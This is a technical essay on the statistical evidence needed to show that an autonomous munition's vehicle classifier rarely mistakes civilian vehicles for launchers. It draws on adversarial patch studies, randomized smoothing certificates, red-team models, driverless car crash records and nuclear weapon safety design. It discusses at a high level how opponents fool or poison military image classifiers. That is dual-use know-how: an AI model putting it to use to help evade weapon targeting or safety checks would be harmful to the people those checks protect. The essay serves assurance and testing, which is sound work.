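Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, argue that the real-world threat from such patches may be overstated. They made patches against four versions of a standard detector, and most worked well when added digitally to test images. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

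Their checks suggest that scale was the main problem. The patches caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, and a patch added digitally to a desert image also worked. But in one digital example, shrinking the patch or the image by about 10% eliminated the effect. This is a serious obstacle for an opponent, who cannot control how large a patch will look to a passing munition.

Hartnett and colleagues also argue that an opponent has simpler options. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. Inexpensive ways to hide vehicles and create decoys already exist, and an adversarial patch is worth the trouble only if it works better than these.

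This evidence suggests that printed patches are a weak threat at long range, but a more capable opponent might do better. Hartnett and colleagues had little computing time, used detectors only loosely suited to the desert, and trained only one of their patches to withstand changes of scale. Their point about simple methods is also a reason to test more, because none of the three studies tried a dummy launcher or ordinary camouflage netting.

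Weak attacks can also matter when the limit is strict. If an opponent contested 10% of encounters with civilian vehicles and made the classifier label them as launchers in 4% of those, the attacks alone would cause a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, four times the munition's limit. The same success rate in hiding launchers would hardly affect whether the classifier met the detection requirement.

### Randomized smoothing

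For one kind of attack, binomial trials can support a claim about the worst input. Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that it answers by majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. Cohen and colleagues calculate how far an opponent could alter the image without changing the vote:

1. Make many copies of one image and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
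2. Run the original classifier on each copy and count how often it gives the leading answer. A small separate batch of copies identifies that answer beforehand.
3. Use the exact binomial bound to find a lower limit q on the chance that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If q is above one half, calculate the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q). Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q.

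If the binomial bound is correct, no alteration smaller than R can change the majority answer. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because altering an image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from this move. Its leading answer would still get a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ) of the votes, where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The leading answer of any other classifier with the same q keeps at least that share, so testers don't need to know the network's weights.

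Suppose testers make 100,000 noisy copies of a picture of a truck and the classifier calls 99,000 of them civilian. At 99.9% confidence, q is 98.9% and the radius R is 2.29σ, or 0.57 if σ is 0.25. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, R rises only to 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies that all get the same answer, roughly twice the figure that Cohen and colleagues give. A radius of 5σ requires 24 million.

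Later work has refined the statistics. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences so that testers can choose the number of copies as they go. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a formula that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes can certify an image even when the leading answer gets less than half.

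Each certificate covers one image, so a claim about encounters needs a second layer of sampling. Suppose each encounter supplied one image, and testers drew 2,304 encounters at random and found every answer both correct and certified to a radius r. They could then be 90% confident that alterations smaller than r can cause errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. (The two extra encounters allow for the 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.)

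Real classifiers have fallen far short of this standard. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with one classifier, and for 12% at a radius of 3 with another. The noise also reduced the classifiers' ordinary accuracy, to 67% and 44% respectively. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a classifier that only separates launchers from civilian vehicles might do better, but it would need to reach 99.9%.

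### Threats outside the radius

The certified radius covers small changes spread over an image or large changes to a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range each. A patch that covers 50 by 50 pixels of a greyscale image and changes each by half the range has a size of 25, which is 44 times the radius of 0.57 in the truck example. Camouflage netting or a dummy launcher would usually change the image even more.

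The certificate also does not show that the answer is right. A classifier that mistakes a crane truck for a launcher may keep making that mistake whatever noise the testers add, and they could then certify the wrong answer to a large radius.

An opponent can also try to stop the classifier from giving an answer. Smoothed classifiers abstain when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius can make them abstain often. The munition would then overlook launchers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes another attack, tampering with the random-number generator that supplies the noise.

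Smoothing is also slow. With only 100 copies per image, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, while the munition's camera records a new frame every 0.03 seconds.

### An opponent who learns

A specified attack has a stable success rate only while the opponent keeps using it in the same way. Suppose an enemy has 20 kinds of camouflage, one of which hides a launcher 60% of the time while the others never work. Testers who try all 20 equally often measure a success rate of 3%. In a war, if crews choose at random at first, the first success takes about 33 engagements on average. Crews with the effective kind are more likely to survive and tell others about it. Once every crew uses it, the success rate is 60%, even though the classifier and the 20 kinds of camouflage are the same as in the test.

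Trials before and after fielding therefore do not come from one distribution, and testers cannot pool them in the binomial formula. The failures also stop being independent, because every copy of the munition carries the same frozen network and a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. An opponent who captures a munition could search for such tricks in a laboratory, without risking any launchers.

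Retraining might remove a weakness, but it may also give the opponent another way to attack. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that a model can get worse as it takes in more field data if an opponent has corrupted that data, especially if nobody notices the corruption.

The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems partly addresses this by requiring live-fire tests to include evasion (deliberate attempts to deceive the system) and data poisoning. Because threats change quickly, test plans must also list the measures that testers will evaluate again in service. The manual does not set a maximum success rate for attacks, so the munition's buyer would have to choose one.

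### What a red team's failure shows

A red team is a group of testers who act as the opponent. If it finds an attack that works, testers can measure that attack's success rate on random encounters. A red team's failure to find an attack is harder to interpret.

An attack's low success rate can result from a flaw in the attack rather than from the network's design. Shrestha and colleagues optimized a decal against one network, and it worked in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as a plain decal. The optimization had failed to converge, and after they repaired it, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

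The simplest model of red-team effort assumes that success is equally likely in every week of work. If a team works for T weeks without success, the upper limit on its weekly rate of success is 2.3/T at 90% confidence. The chance that an equally skilled opponent succeeds within E weeks could then be as high as:

1 − 0.1^(E/T)

An opponent who works as long as the red team did could have a 90% chance of success. To show that this chance is at most 10%, the red team would have to work about 22 times as long as the opponent. A wartime enemy may have hundreds of people working for years, so few buyers could afford that much testing.

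The constant rate is also hard to justify. A team's weekly rate of success rises if it learns as it works and falls if it tries its best ideas first. If the rate grows in proportion to the time already spent, the red team needs to work only about five times as long as the opponent. Testers can't tell which model is right from a long run without success alone. They could set several teams to work on older versions of the classifier with known weaknesses and record how long each takes to find one. This would give them some data on how the rate changes over time and on the teams' skill, but a new method of attack could still make the estimate obsolete.

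## The record of systems already in use

A system in service meets real opponents, weather and traffic, so nobody has to guess the operational profile or, as a red team must, what an opponent will try. It can also supply far more trials than a test range. A hundred surveillance systems that each examine 1,000 vehicles a day would produce 100,000 encounters in one day, 43 times as many as the munition's zero-failure test requires. These encounters count as evidence only if someone finds out which answers were wrong. Driverless cars have the best public record, partly because serious crashes are hard to overlook.

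### 275 million miles without a death

The RAND study mentioned earlier is *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016). By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

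Even a very safe car could fail this test. A car that caused deaths at half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%. A single death during the test raises the requirement to 435 million miles.

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough.

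### What the driverless mileage can resolve

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. During many of those miles, a human was ready to take over and might have prevented crashes. Miles with nobody at the wheel are better evidence, and Waymo's public count of these reached 127 million by September 2025.

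In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark for each of three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% rarer (95% interval 87% to 99%).

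The study did not test deaths separately. At the national human rate, there would be 0.6 deaths on average in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing no deaths. Over 127 million miles, the chance is still 25%. The mileage is therefore enough to show a difference in injuries, including serious ones, but not yet in deaths.

### Routes, baselines and software updates

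An operator chooses where its cars drive. If they stay on slow city streets, the national death rate is the wrong comparison, because it includes fast rural roads. Kusano and colleagues matched their benchmark to the same locations, road types and vehicle types. Some differences, such as the time of day, probably remain. If human drivers on the chosen routes crashed half as often as the benchmark suggests, an apparent 80% reduction would really be 60%. Only a much larger error could explain away a 96% reduction.

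Reporting can bias the comparison in either direction. American operators of self-driving cars must report crashes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report minor ones to the police, which makes the self-driving cars look worse. On the other hand, Waymo supplied the mileage, and its employees wrote the study. Independent researchers can check the crash reports, but they depend on the company for the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

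The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Suppose a fleet has driven 95 million miles and then installs an update that doubles its rate of serious crashes. After another 5 million miles, the average rate for the whole record would be only 5% higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rate can still be treated as roughly constant if a conventional safety system stops the car whenever the learned software makes a dangerous mistake, since updates to the learned software may then have little effect on the overall rate. They call this only a first approximation, because an update also changes the mistakes that the safety system has to catch.

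Moving to a new area raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that moves from an area where 14% of scenarios involve adverse conditions to one where 9% do. The assessor is therefore 90% sure that the vehicle will do no worse in the new area. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, conservative Bayesian inference gives 84% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this to about 90%, and more of them would add little. The munition's buyer could not easily use this argument, because a weapon faces harder conditions in a war than on a training range.

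### Confidence bootstrapping

An operator can't collect 275 million miles before releasing the first car. Bishop and colleagues proposed confidence bootstrapping as a way round this. The operator releases a few cars, claims only that they will probably be safe for a short period, and expands the fleet as failure-free use accumulates. Salako and Muhammad explain that conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation in each period.

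Rushby and colleagues had already used this reasoning to explain how aviation certification might work. An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 in tests before certification. Certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then support a claim about the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

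For a small example, suppose that a driverless shuttle has completed r journeys without a serious crash and the operator wants to run m more. Let q be the assessor's prior probability that the shuttle has no fault that could cause such a crash. If it does have one, let x be the chance of a crash per journey. Then:

Chance of m more safe journeys = [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ʳ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ʳ]

The assessor has no belief about x, so uses the value that makes this chance smallest. If m equals r, the smallest chance is 2√q ÷ (1 + √q).

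| Journeys released next | Lowest chance that all are safe, q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many as completed so far | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| As many as completed so far | 83% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Ten times as many | 60% | 92.7% | 99.3% |

With q at 90%, an operator with 1,000 safe journeys can release 1,000 more and be at least 97.4% sure that none will end in a serious crash. If none does, the same figure applies to the next 2,000, and then to the next 4,000. Ten such doublings bring the total past a million journeys. The chance of completing all ten stages without a serious crash is at least 90%. This is higher than the 77% given by multiplying the ten 97.4% figures together, because no single value of x is the worst at every stage.

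The method needs a strong prior. If q is zero, the formula gives no guarantee, however long the record, because x could be arbitrarily high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This subsystem may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. The operator must also learn of failures quickly enough to stop the next expansion.

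For the munition's classifier, q is zero once anyone has seen it make a mistake. The buyer can still limit the harm by using a small first batch. If the classifier fails on at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, 20 munitions that each pass 50 civilian vehicles should cause no more than one misidentification on average. The buyer would need to learn what those munitions did before using more.

### Why weapons seldom build such a record

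Many weapons are never fired. When an army does fire them, it often cannot tell what they hit, because the weapon destroys itself and much of the evidence, and the wreck may lie in enemy territory. Suppose an army fires 200 munitions in a war and each passes 50 civilian vehicles. That makes 10,000 encounters, over four times as many as in the zero-failure test. A classifier exactly at the limit would misidentify ten vehicles on average, but if investigators discover only one misidentification in five, there is a 14% chance that they will find none. A record of 10,000 encounters with no known misidentifications would then be slightly weaker evidence than passing the original test.

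The denominator is also uncertain, because the munition passes most vehicles without attacking them, and nobody will know how many unless it transmits its images before impact. A transmitted image shows the classifier's input, which may not be enough to tell a launcher from a crane truck.

Even when a record exists, secrecy makes it harder to use. Armed forces have good reason to hide which vehicles their weapons fail to recognize, so outside analysts see neither the failures nor the total number of encounters. The enemy also changes its camouflage and decoys in response to the weapon, so last month's encounters may be a poor guide to next month's, whereas an airline can expect most of next year's flights to resemble this year's.

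### Surveillance and target nomination

Software that analyzes video or proposes targets is used far more often than a missile. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) describes Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017 that automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video. It helps commands locate objects and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Such a system could quickly accumulate millions of trials, but someone would still have to determine which of its answers were right.

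Analysts usually check what the software flags and ignore the rest. Suppose a system examines a million objects and flags 1,000 as targets, of which analysts confirm 900. That means 90% of its flags are correct, but this figure doesn't account for the targets it missed. If analysts then review a random 10,000 of the other 999,000 objects and find five targets, the system probably missed about 500 and detected 64% of all targets. With only five found, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 85%. Reviewers should not see the software's answer first, because they may just agree with it.

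Acting on an answer can also destroy the evidence needed to score it. Salako and Muhammad discuss this problem for a safety monitor in a driverless car. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Researchers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the braking, but the result depends on how well they model the other drivers. A strike on a nominated building raises the same problem. If the people inside are dead and the building has collapsed, investigators may never establish whether it was a command post. A report that the strike succeeded may mean only that the weapon hit the building.

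Cases where nobody intervened are easier to score. In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, an American trial of vehicle safety warnings, researchers recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second. Analysts could use these records to separate valid alerts from false ones and identify dangers the system had missed. A surveillance programme could similarly store its images and score a random sample once better information arrives, for instance from a later flight at closer range.

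### Monitoring after fielding

Such a sample can also reveal when a system gets worse. Suppose analysts check 200 random encounters a day and raise an alarm if they find six or more failures in ten days. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, they expect two failures and have about a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the rate rises to 5 in 1,000, they expect ten failures and have a 93% chance of raising the alarm within ten days. The number of checks is modest, but analysts need a reliable way to identify each vehicle, which may be hard to arrange in a war.

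It is unclear how many military systems will get even this much attention. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon AI projects from June to August 2025. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 cases by February 2026.

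KJZZ reports that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have planned that far ahead. The three uncertain answers therefore don't mean that three fielded systems are running unmonitored. The seven positive answers describe intentions, and don't establish whether monitoring would measure failure rates or only check that the software was running. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, encourage monitoring, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not binding.

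Officials told GAO that the job of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division includes building trust through testing and monitoring. By February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

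Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for metrics of how new AI capabilities affect the mission. A target-nomination system could score well on such a metric by finding more targets sooner, even if it also misidentified more civilian vehicles, so the buyer would need to track misidentifications separately.

Contracts can be another obstacle. In a separate report on federal purchasing of AI, GAO listed monitoring performance and obtaining data rights among long-standing problems, and added that a model's performance may degrade over time. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's October report, says an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers were not transparent enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. The munition's buyer should therefore secure, before signing the contract, the right to log every answer with the sensor data and software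 version behind it.

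## Nuclear weapon safety: one-in-a-billion claims that rest on design

A record of use can measure a failure rate only if failures sometimes happen. The United States requires that a nuclear weapon in normal storage have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding by accident in its lifetime, and no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. Demonstrating directly that weapons meet this limit, at 90% confidence, would take 2.3 billion weapon lifetimes. Engineers instead argue from the weapon's design, which is the last kind of evidence on the list that the munition's supplier might offer.

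### The criteria and the Walske letter

The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (Department of Defense, 2014) limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. A December 2024 instruction still relies on the manual (Department of Defense, 2024).

| Situation | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch (warheads) or before the pre-arm signal (bombs) | 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime |
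| Abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash, before the same point | 1 in 10⁶ per exposure or accident |
| Warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10⁴ |
| Bomb after the pre-arm signal, if the explosion would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 10³ |
| Conventional explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 10⁶ for a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The last row gives the one-point safety rule. A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive, which a crash or fire would probably set off at a single point. The nuclear design itself must meet this rule without relying on switches or other safing devices.

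The other limits cover only explosions caused by component malfunctions "in the absence of any input signals", apart from specified ones such as monitoring signals. They don't cover explosions caused by a person sending a real arming signal, whether by mistake or on purpose. The department tries to prevent that with codes and a rule that two authorized people must normally be present. In an earlier edition of the manual, the Department of Defense (1996) explained that to "prevent" an event meant to minimize its possibility, without absolute assurance that it would not happen.

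The figures date from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how Walske arrived at them. Earlier requirements typically set a limit of 1 in a million, but it was unclear whether this applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. If it applied to each of about 10,000 weapons, the chance of an accidental explosion somewhere would be about 1 in 100, which was politically unacceptable. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, had meant 1 in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and chose 1 in a billion for normal conditions, which reduced the risk for the stockpile to 1 in 100,000. The limit therefore came from a judgement about acceptable national risk, and nobody had measured whether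 weapons met it.

Walske wrote in his letter that he expected the new standards to add nothing to development time or cost. This was optimistic, because the designs of the time could not support the figures. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* counts more than 35 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents from 1950 to 1960. Thirty-five accidents without a nuclear explosion would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 16 on the probability of an explosion per accident, at 90% confidence. Even that limit is too generous, because in the early accidents the nuclear material was still separate from the rest of the weapon.

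### How the barriers work

Sandia's engineers began to study how weapon parts behave in accidents, and the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and shorted, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or stray signal could close a switch. Since they could not foresee every accident, they looked for parts that would respond predictably in nearly all of them. The resulting approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, has three main principles:

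- Isolation keeps energy away from the parts that can cause a detonation.
- Incompatibility means that only a signal unlike anything in an accident can let that energy through.
- Inoperability means that a part essential to a detonation stops working before the isolation fails.

Engineers isolate the explosive, the detonators and the firing set (the electronics that fire the detonators) by enclosing them in an exclusion region. Its walls form a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that keeps out electromagnetic energy such as lightning.

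The arming signal enters through a strong link, a mechanical switch that stays in its safe position even if an accident destroys it. The switch lets the arming signal through only after receiving a unique signal, a complex pattern that engineers choose because storage and accidents are extremely unlikely to produce it. Many older switches needed only 28 volts, which a short circuit in the aircraft could supply. A wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently. The weapon does not hold the right pattern until the crew deliberately arms it, so damaged wiring cannot release a stored copy.

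If the pattern has 24 steps, with two possible pulses at each, a random sequence would match it 1 time in 16.8 million, and the lock allows only one attempt. But accidents do not produce random sequences. A loose wire is more likely to give a steady voltage or a regular series of pulses, so engineers have to avoid patterns that resemble these. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes abnormal environments as "ill-defined", so a count of possible patterns cannot give the failure probability in a real accident.

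No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also has weak links, which are parts that it needs in order to explode and that fail permanently under stress. A thermal weak link may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barriers and strong links would fail. Other weak links respond to impact or crushing.

Engineers can measure the temperature at which each part fails, so they need far fewer tests to support the claim that weak links fail before strong links than they would if they only counted successes. Suppose that weak links fail at 300°C on average, with a standard deviation of 30°C, and strong links at 550°C, with a standard deviation of 40°C. The difference then averages 250°C, with a standard deviation of 50°C. If both temperatures are normally distributed, the strong link would fail first about 1 time in 3.5 million.

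A few dozen tests could establish those averages and standard deviations, but they couldn't show whether the bell curve holds so far from the average. If a factory fitted the wrong material to 1 weak link in 10,000, that error would matter far more than the calculated overlap. The two parts must also heat up together, since a fire on one side of the weapon might reach the strong link first. The weapons laboratories therefore model many kinds of accident on computers and use physical tests to calibrate the models.

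### The arithmetic of combining barriers

A modern weapon nests several sets of barriers and links inside one another. If three of these safety subsystems each fail 1 time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, then as Weaver explains:

Chance that all three fail = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

Testing the subsystems separately takes far fewer trials. If each subsystem completes 3,400 trials without a failure, or 10,200 in all, testers can be at least 90% confident that all three meet their limits.

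Now suppose that some shared cause, such as an unusually hot fire or a mistake in assembly, defeats all three subsystems at once. If s is its probability and p is the chance that each of m subsystems fails for its own reasons, then:

Chance that all fail = s + (1 − s) × pᵐ

The table uses a shared cause with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

| Subsystems, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with the shared cause |
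|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

With three subsystems, the shared cause makes total failure 10,000 times more likely, and adding a fourth barely helps. Yet this cause would account for only about 1% of each subsystem's failures, and it would have only about a 10% chance of occurring at all in the 10,200 trials. If it did occur, testers who saw one subsystem fail by itself would have no reason to suspect the others.

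Testing also cannot establish that the barriers are independent. To rule out shared causes of failure at the one-in-a-billion level, engineers would need the 2.3 billion trials they hoped to avoid. They have to argue from physics that no single event can defeat barriers that work in different ways. Sandia National Laboratories also asks that the people who assess the design be independent, with separate funding and management.

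### Evidence against easy independence

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed with little damage. Weaver quotes a 1969 memo in which Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that the bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch in its "safe" position kept the firing signal from the explosives.

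If each mechanism had failed independently 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing at least three in one accident would have been about 4 in a billion. A shared cause is a much better explanation. Some safety devices of that period used acceleration or air pressure to detect a real attack, and a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft can experience similar conditions. Jones also noted several occasions when weapons had flown with the last switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

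By 1990, only half of the weapons in the stockpile had the enhanced safety design, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it. Weaver takes this figure from a report that a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell made to the House Armed Services Committee that year. The other weapons lacked at least part of the hardware on which the three-barrier argument depends, so the argument did not apply to them. Cost was one reason for the delay, and the military also feared that extra safety devices would make weapons less reliable.

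In software, the shared cause can be the difficulty of the problem itself, because programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write many versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

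Let h(x) be the chance that a separately written version fails on input x. Averaging over the inputs gives:

Chance that two versions both fail = (average of h)² + variance of h

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the first term alone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails 1 time in 1,000, but both fail 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts.

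Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. In their example, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

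### Civil aviation's one in a billion

Aviation also relies on architecture and process to meet its target for failures that could destroy an aircraft, about one in a billion per flight hour. Three computers that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail within the same hour about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli find this assumption reasonable for physical faults when the computers have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated and shielded. But three copies of one program contain the same faults, so their failure rates can't be multiplied this way. For software, aviation relies on the development assurance levels described earlier.

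A nuclear weapon in storage is easier to make safe than an airliner because it is safe as long as it does nothing. Its designers can have it lock permanently after an unexpected signal, but a flight-control system cannot be made safe this way because the aircraft needs it to keep flying. The munition is more like the nuclear weapon in this respect, since it can refrain from attacking.

Barriers also make a weapon less likely to work when it is supposed to. If each of three barriers wrongly blocks 1 legitimate use in 100, the weapon fails in about 3% of legitimate uses. In the late 1950s the US Army opposed an extra safety switch on missile warheads for this reason.

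### What a learned component can borrow

The munition's buyer can reserve the strictest failure-rate claims for the simple parts around the network and set a limit for the network that trials can demonstrate.

| Event to prevent | Barrier | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead arms before release | A mechanical switch modelled on a strong link | Analysis of the design and tests of its parts to destruction |
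| The munition attacks outside the permitted area | Code that compares its position with a stored boundary | Proof or millions of automated tests of the code, and measured navigation errors |
| The munition attacks after its time limit | A timer that cuts power to the fuze | Analysis of the circuit and tests of the timer |
| The munition attacks a civilian vehicle inside the area | The network, perhaps with a separate checker | Random encounters, at least 2,302 without a failure |

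The first three barriers don't depend on the network's weights, so the arguments for them still hold when the supplier retrains the network. Their failure rates could be far lower than the network's, but the buyer still has to look for shared causes of failure, such as a power surge that damages both the timer and the arming switch.

Zhao also studies systems with two channels in which one is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. For the munition, let p be the network's misidentification rate and q the probability that the boundary code is free of faults. In the worst case, faulty code fails whenever the network does. Then, for a civilian vehicle outside the permitted area:

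Chance of an attack ≤ p × (1 − q)

The formula requires the network's errors to be unrelated to whether the code has faults. This assumption is easier to accept than independence between two sets of failures, because the code is either faulty or not before any vehicle appears. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor can justify 99.9% confidence that the code has no faults, the limit is 1 in a million.

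That figure assumes the code receives the right position. If jamming produces a false position inside the area in 1% of encounters outside it, about 1 in 100,000 encounters with civilian vehicles outside the area could end in an attack, even with perfect code. The buyer would gain more from better navigation, or from a rule against attacking when the position is doubtful, than from further proof of the code.

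### Misidentification inside the permitted area

Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability do not prevent misidentifications inside the area. Engineers cannot isolate the network from images, because it needs them to identify launchers. They can design a unique signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate, but they have no control over what launchers look like, and a crane truck may produce nearly the same image. A misidentification also produces no heat or shock that could disable a weak link in time.

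A separate checker could block some of the network's mistakes. If the network misidentifies 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 and the checker approves 1 in 100 of those errors, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000. But the 1 in 100 must be the checker's error rate on vehicles the network has already misidentified, which could be much higher than its rate on vehicles in general. A second network trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes. If it approves half of the first network's errors, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000.

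Testers could measure the overlap by giving the checker a random sample of the network's errors. If the checker vetoes all 22 errors in a sample, testers can be 90% confident that it approves at most 1 in 10. But a network that fails 1 time in 1,000 needs about 22,000 encounters to produce 22 errors. Testing the pair directly takes about as many, since 23,025 encounters without a wrongful attack declaration would show, with the same confidence, a combined rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Errors from simulation or from older versions of the network are easier to collect, but they may not resemble the current network's errors.

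A checker that uses different information is more promising. For example, it could measure each vehicle's length by radar and veto an attack on anything much shorter than a launcher. Engineers could analyse this rule and measure the radar's errors. A painted pattern that fooled the camera would not change a delivery van's length. However, the checker would still approve a crane truck as long as a launcher, and it would veto some real launchers. If the network detects 85% of launchers and the checker vetoes a tenth of those, the munition declares only 76.5% of launchers, which is below the required 80%.

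The buyer can also reduce the number of opportunities for error. At the 1-in-1,000 limit, the chance of misidentifying at least one of 50 civilian vehicles is 5%, as calculated earlier. If a smaller permitted area cuts the number of civilian vehicles to five and the mix of vehicles stays the same, the chance falls to 0.5%.
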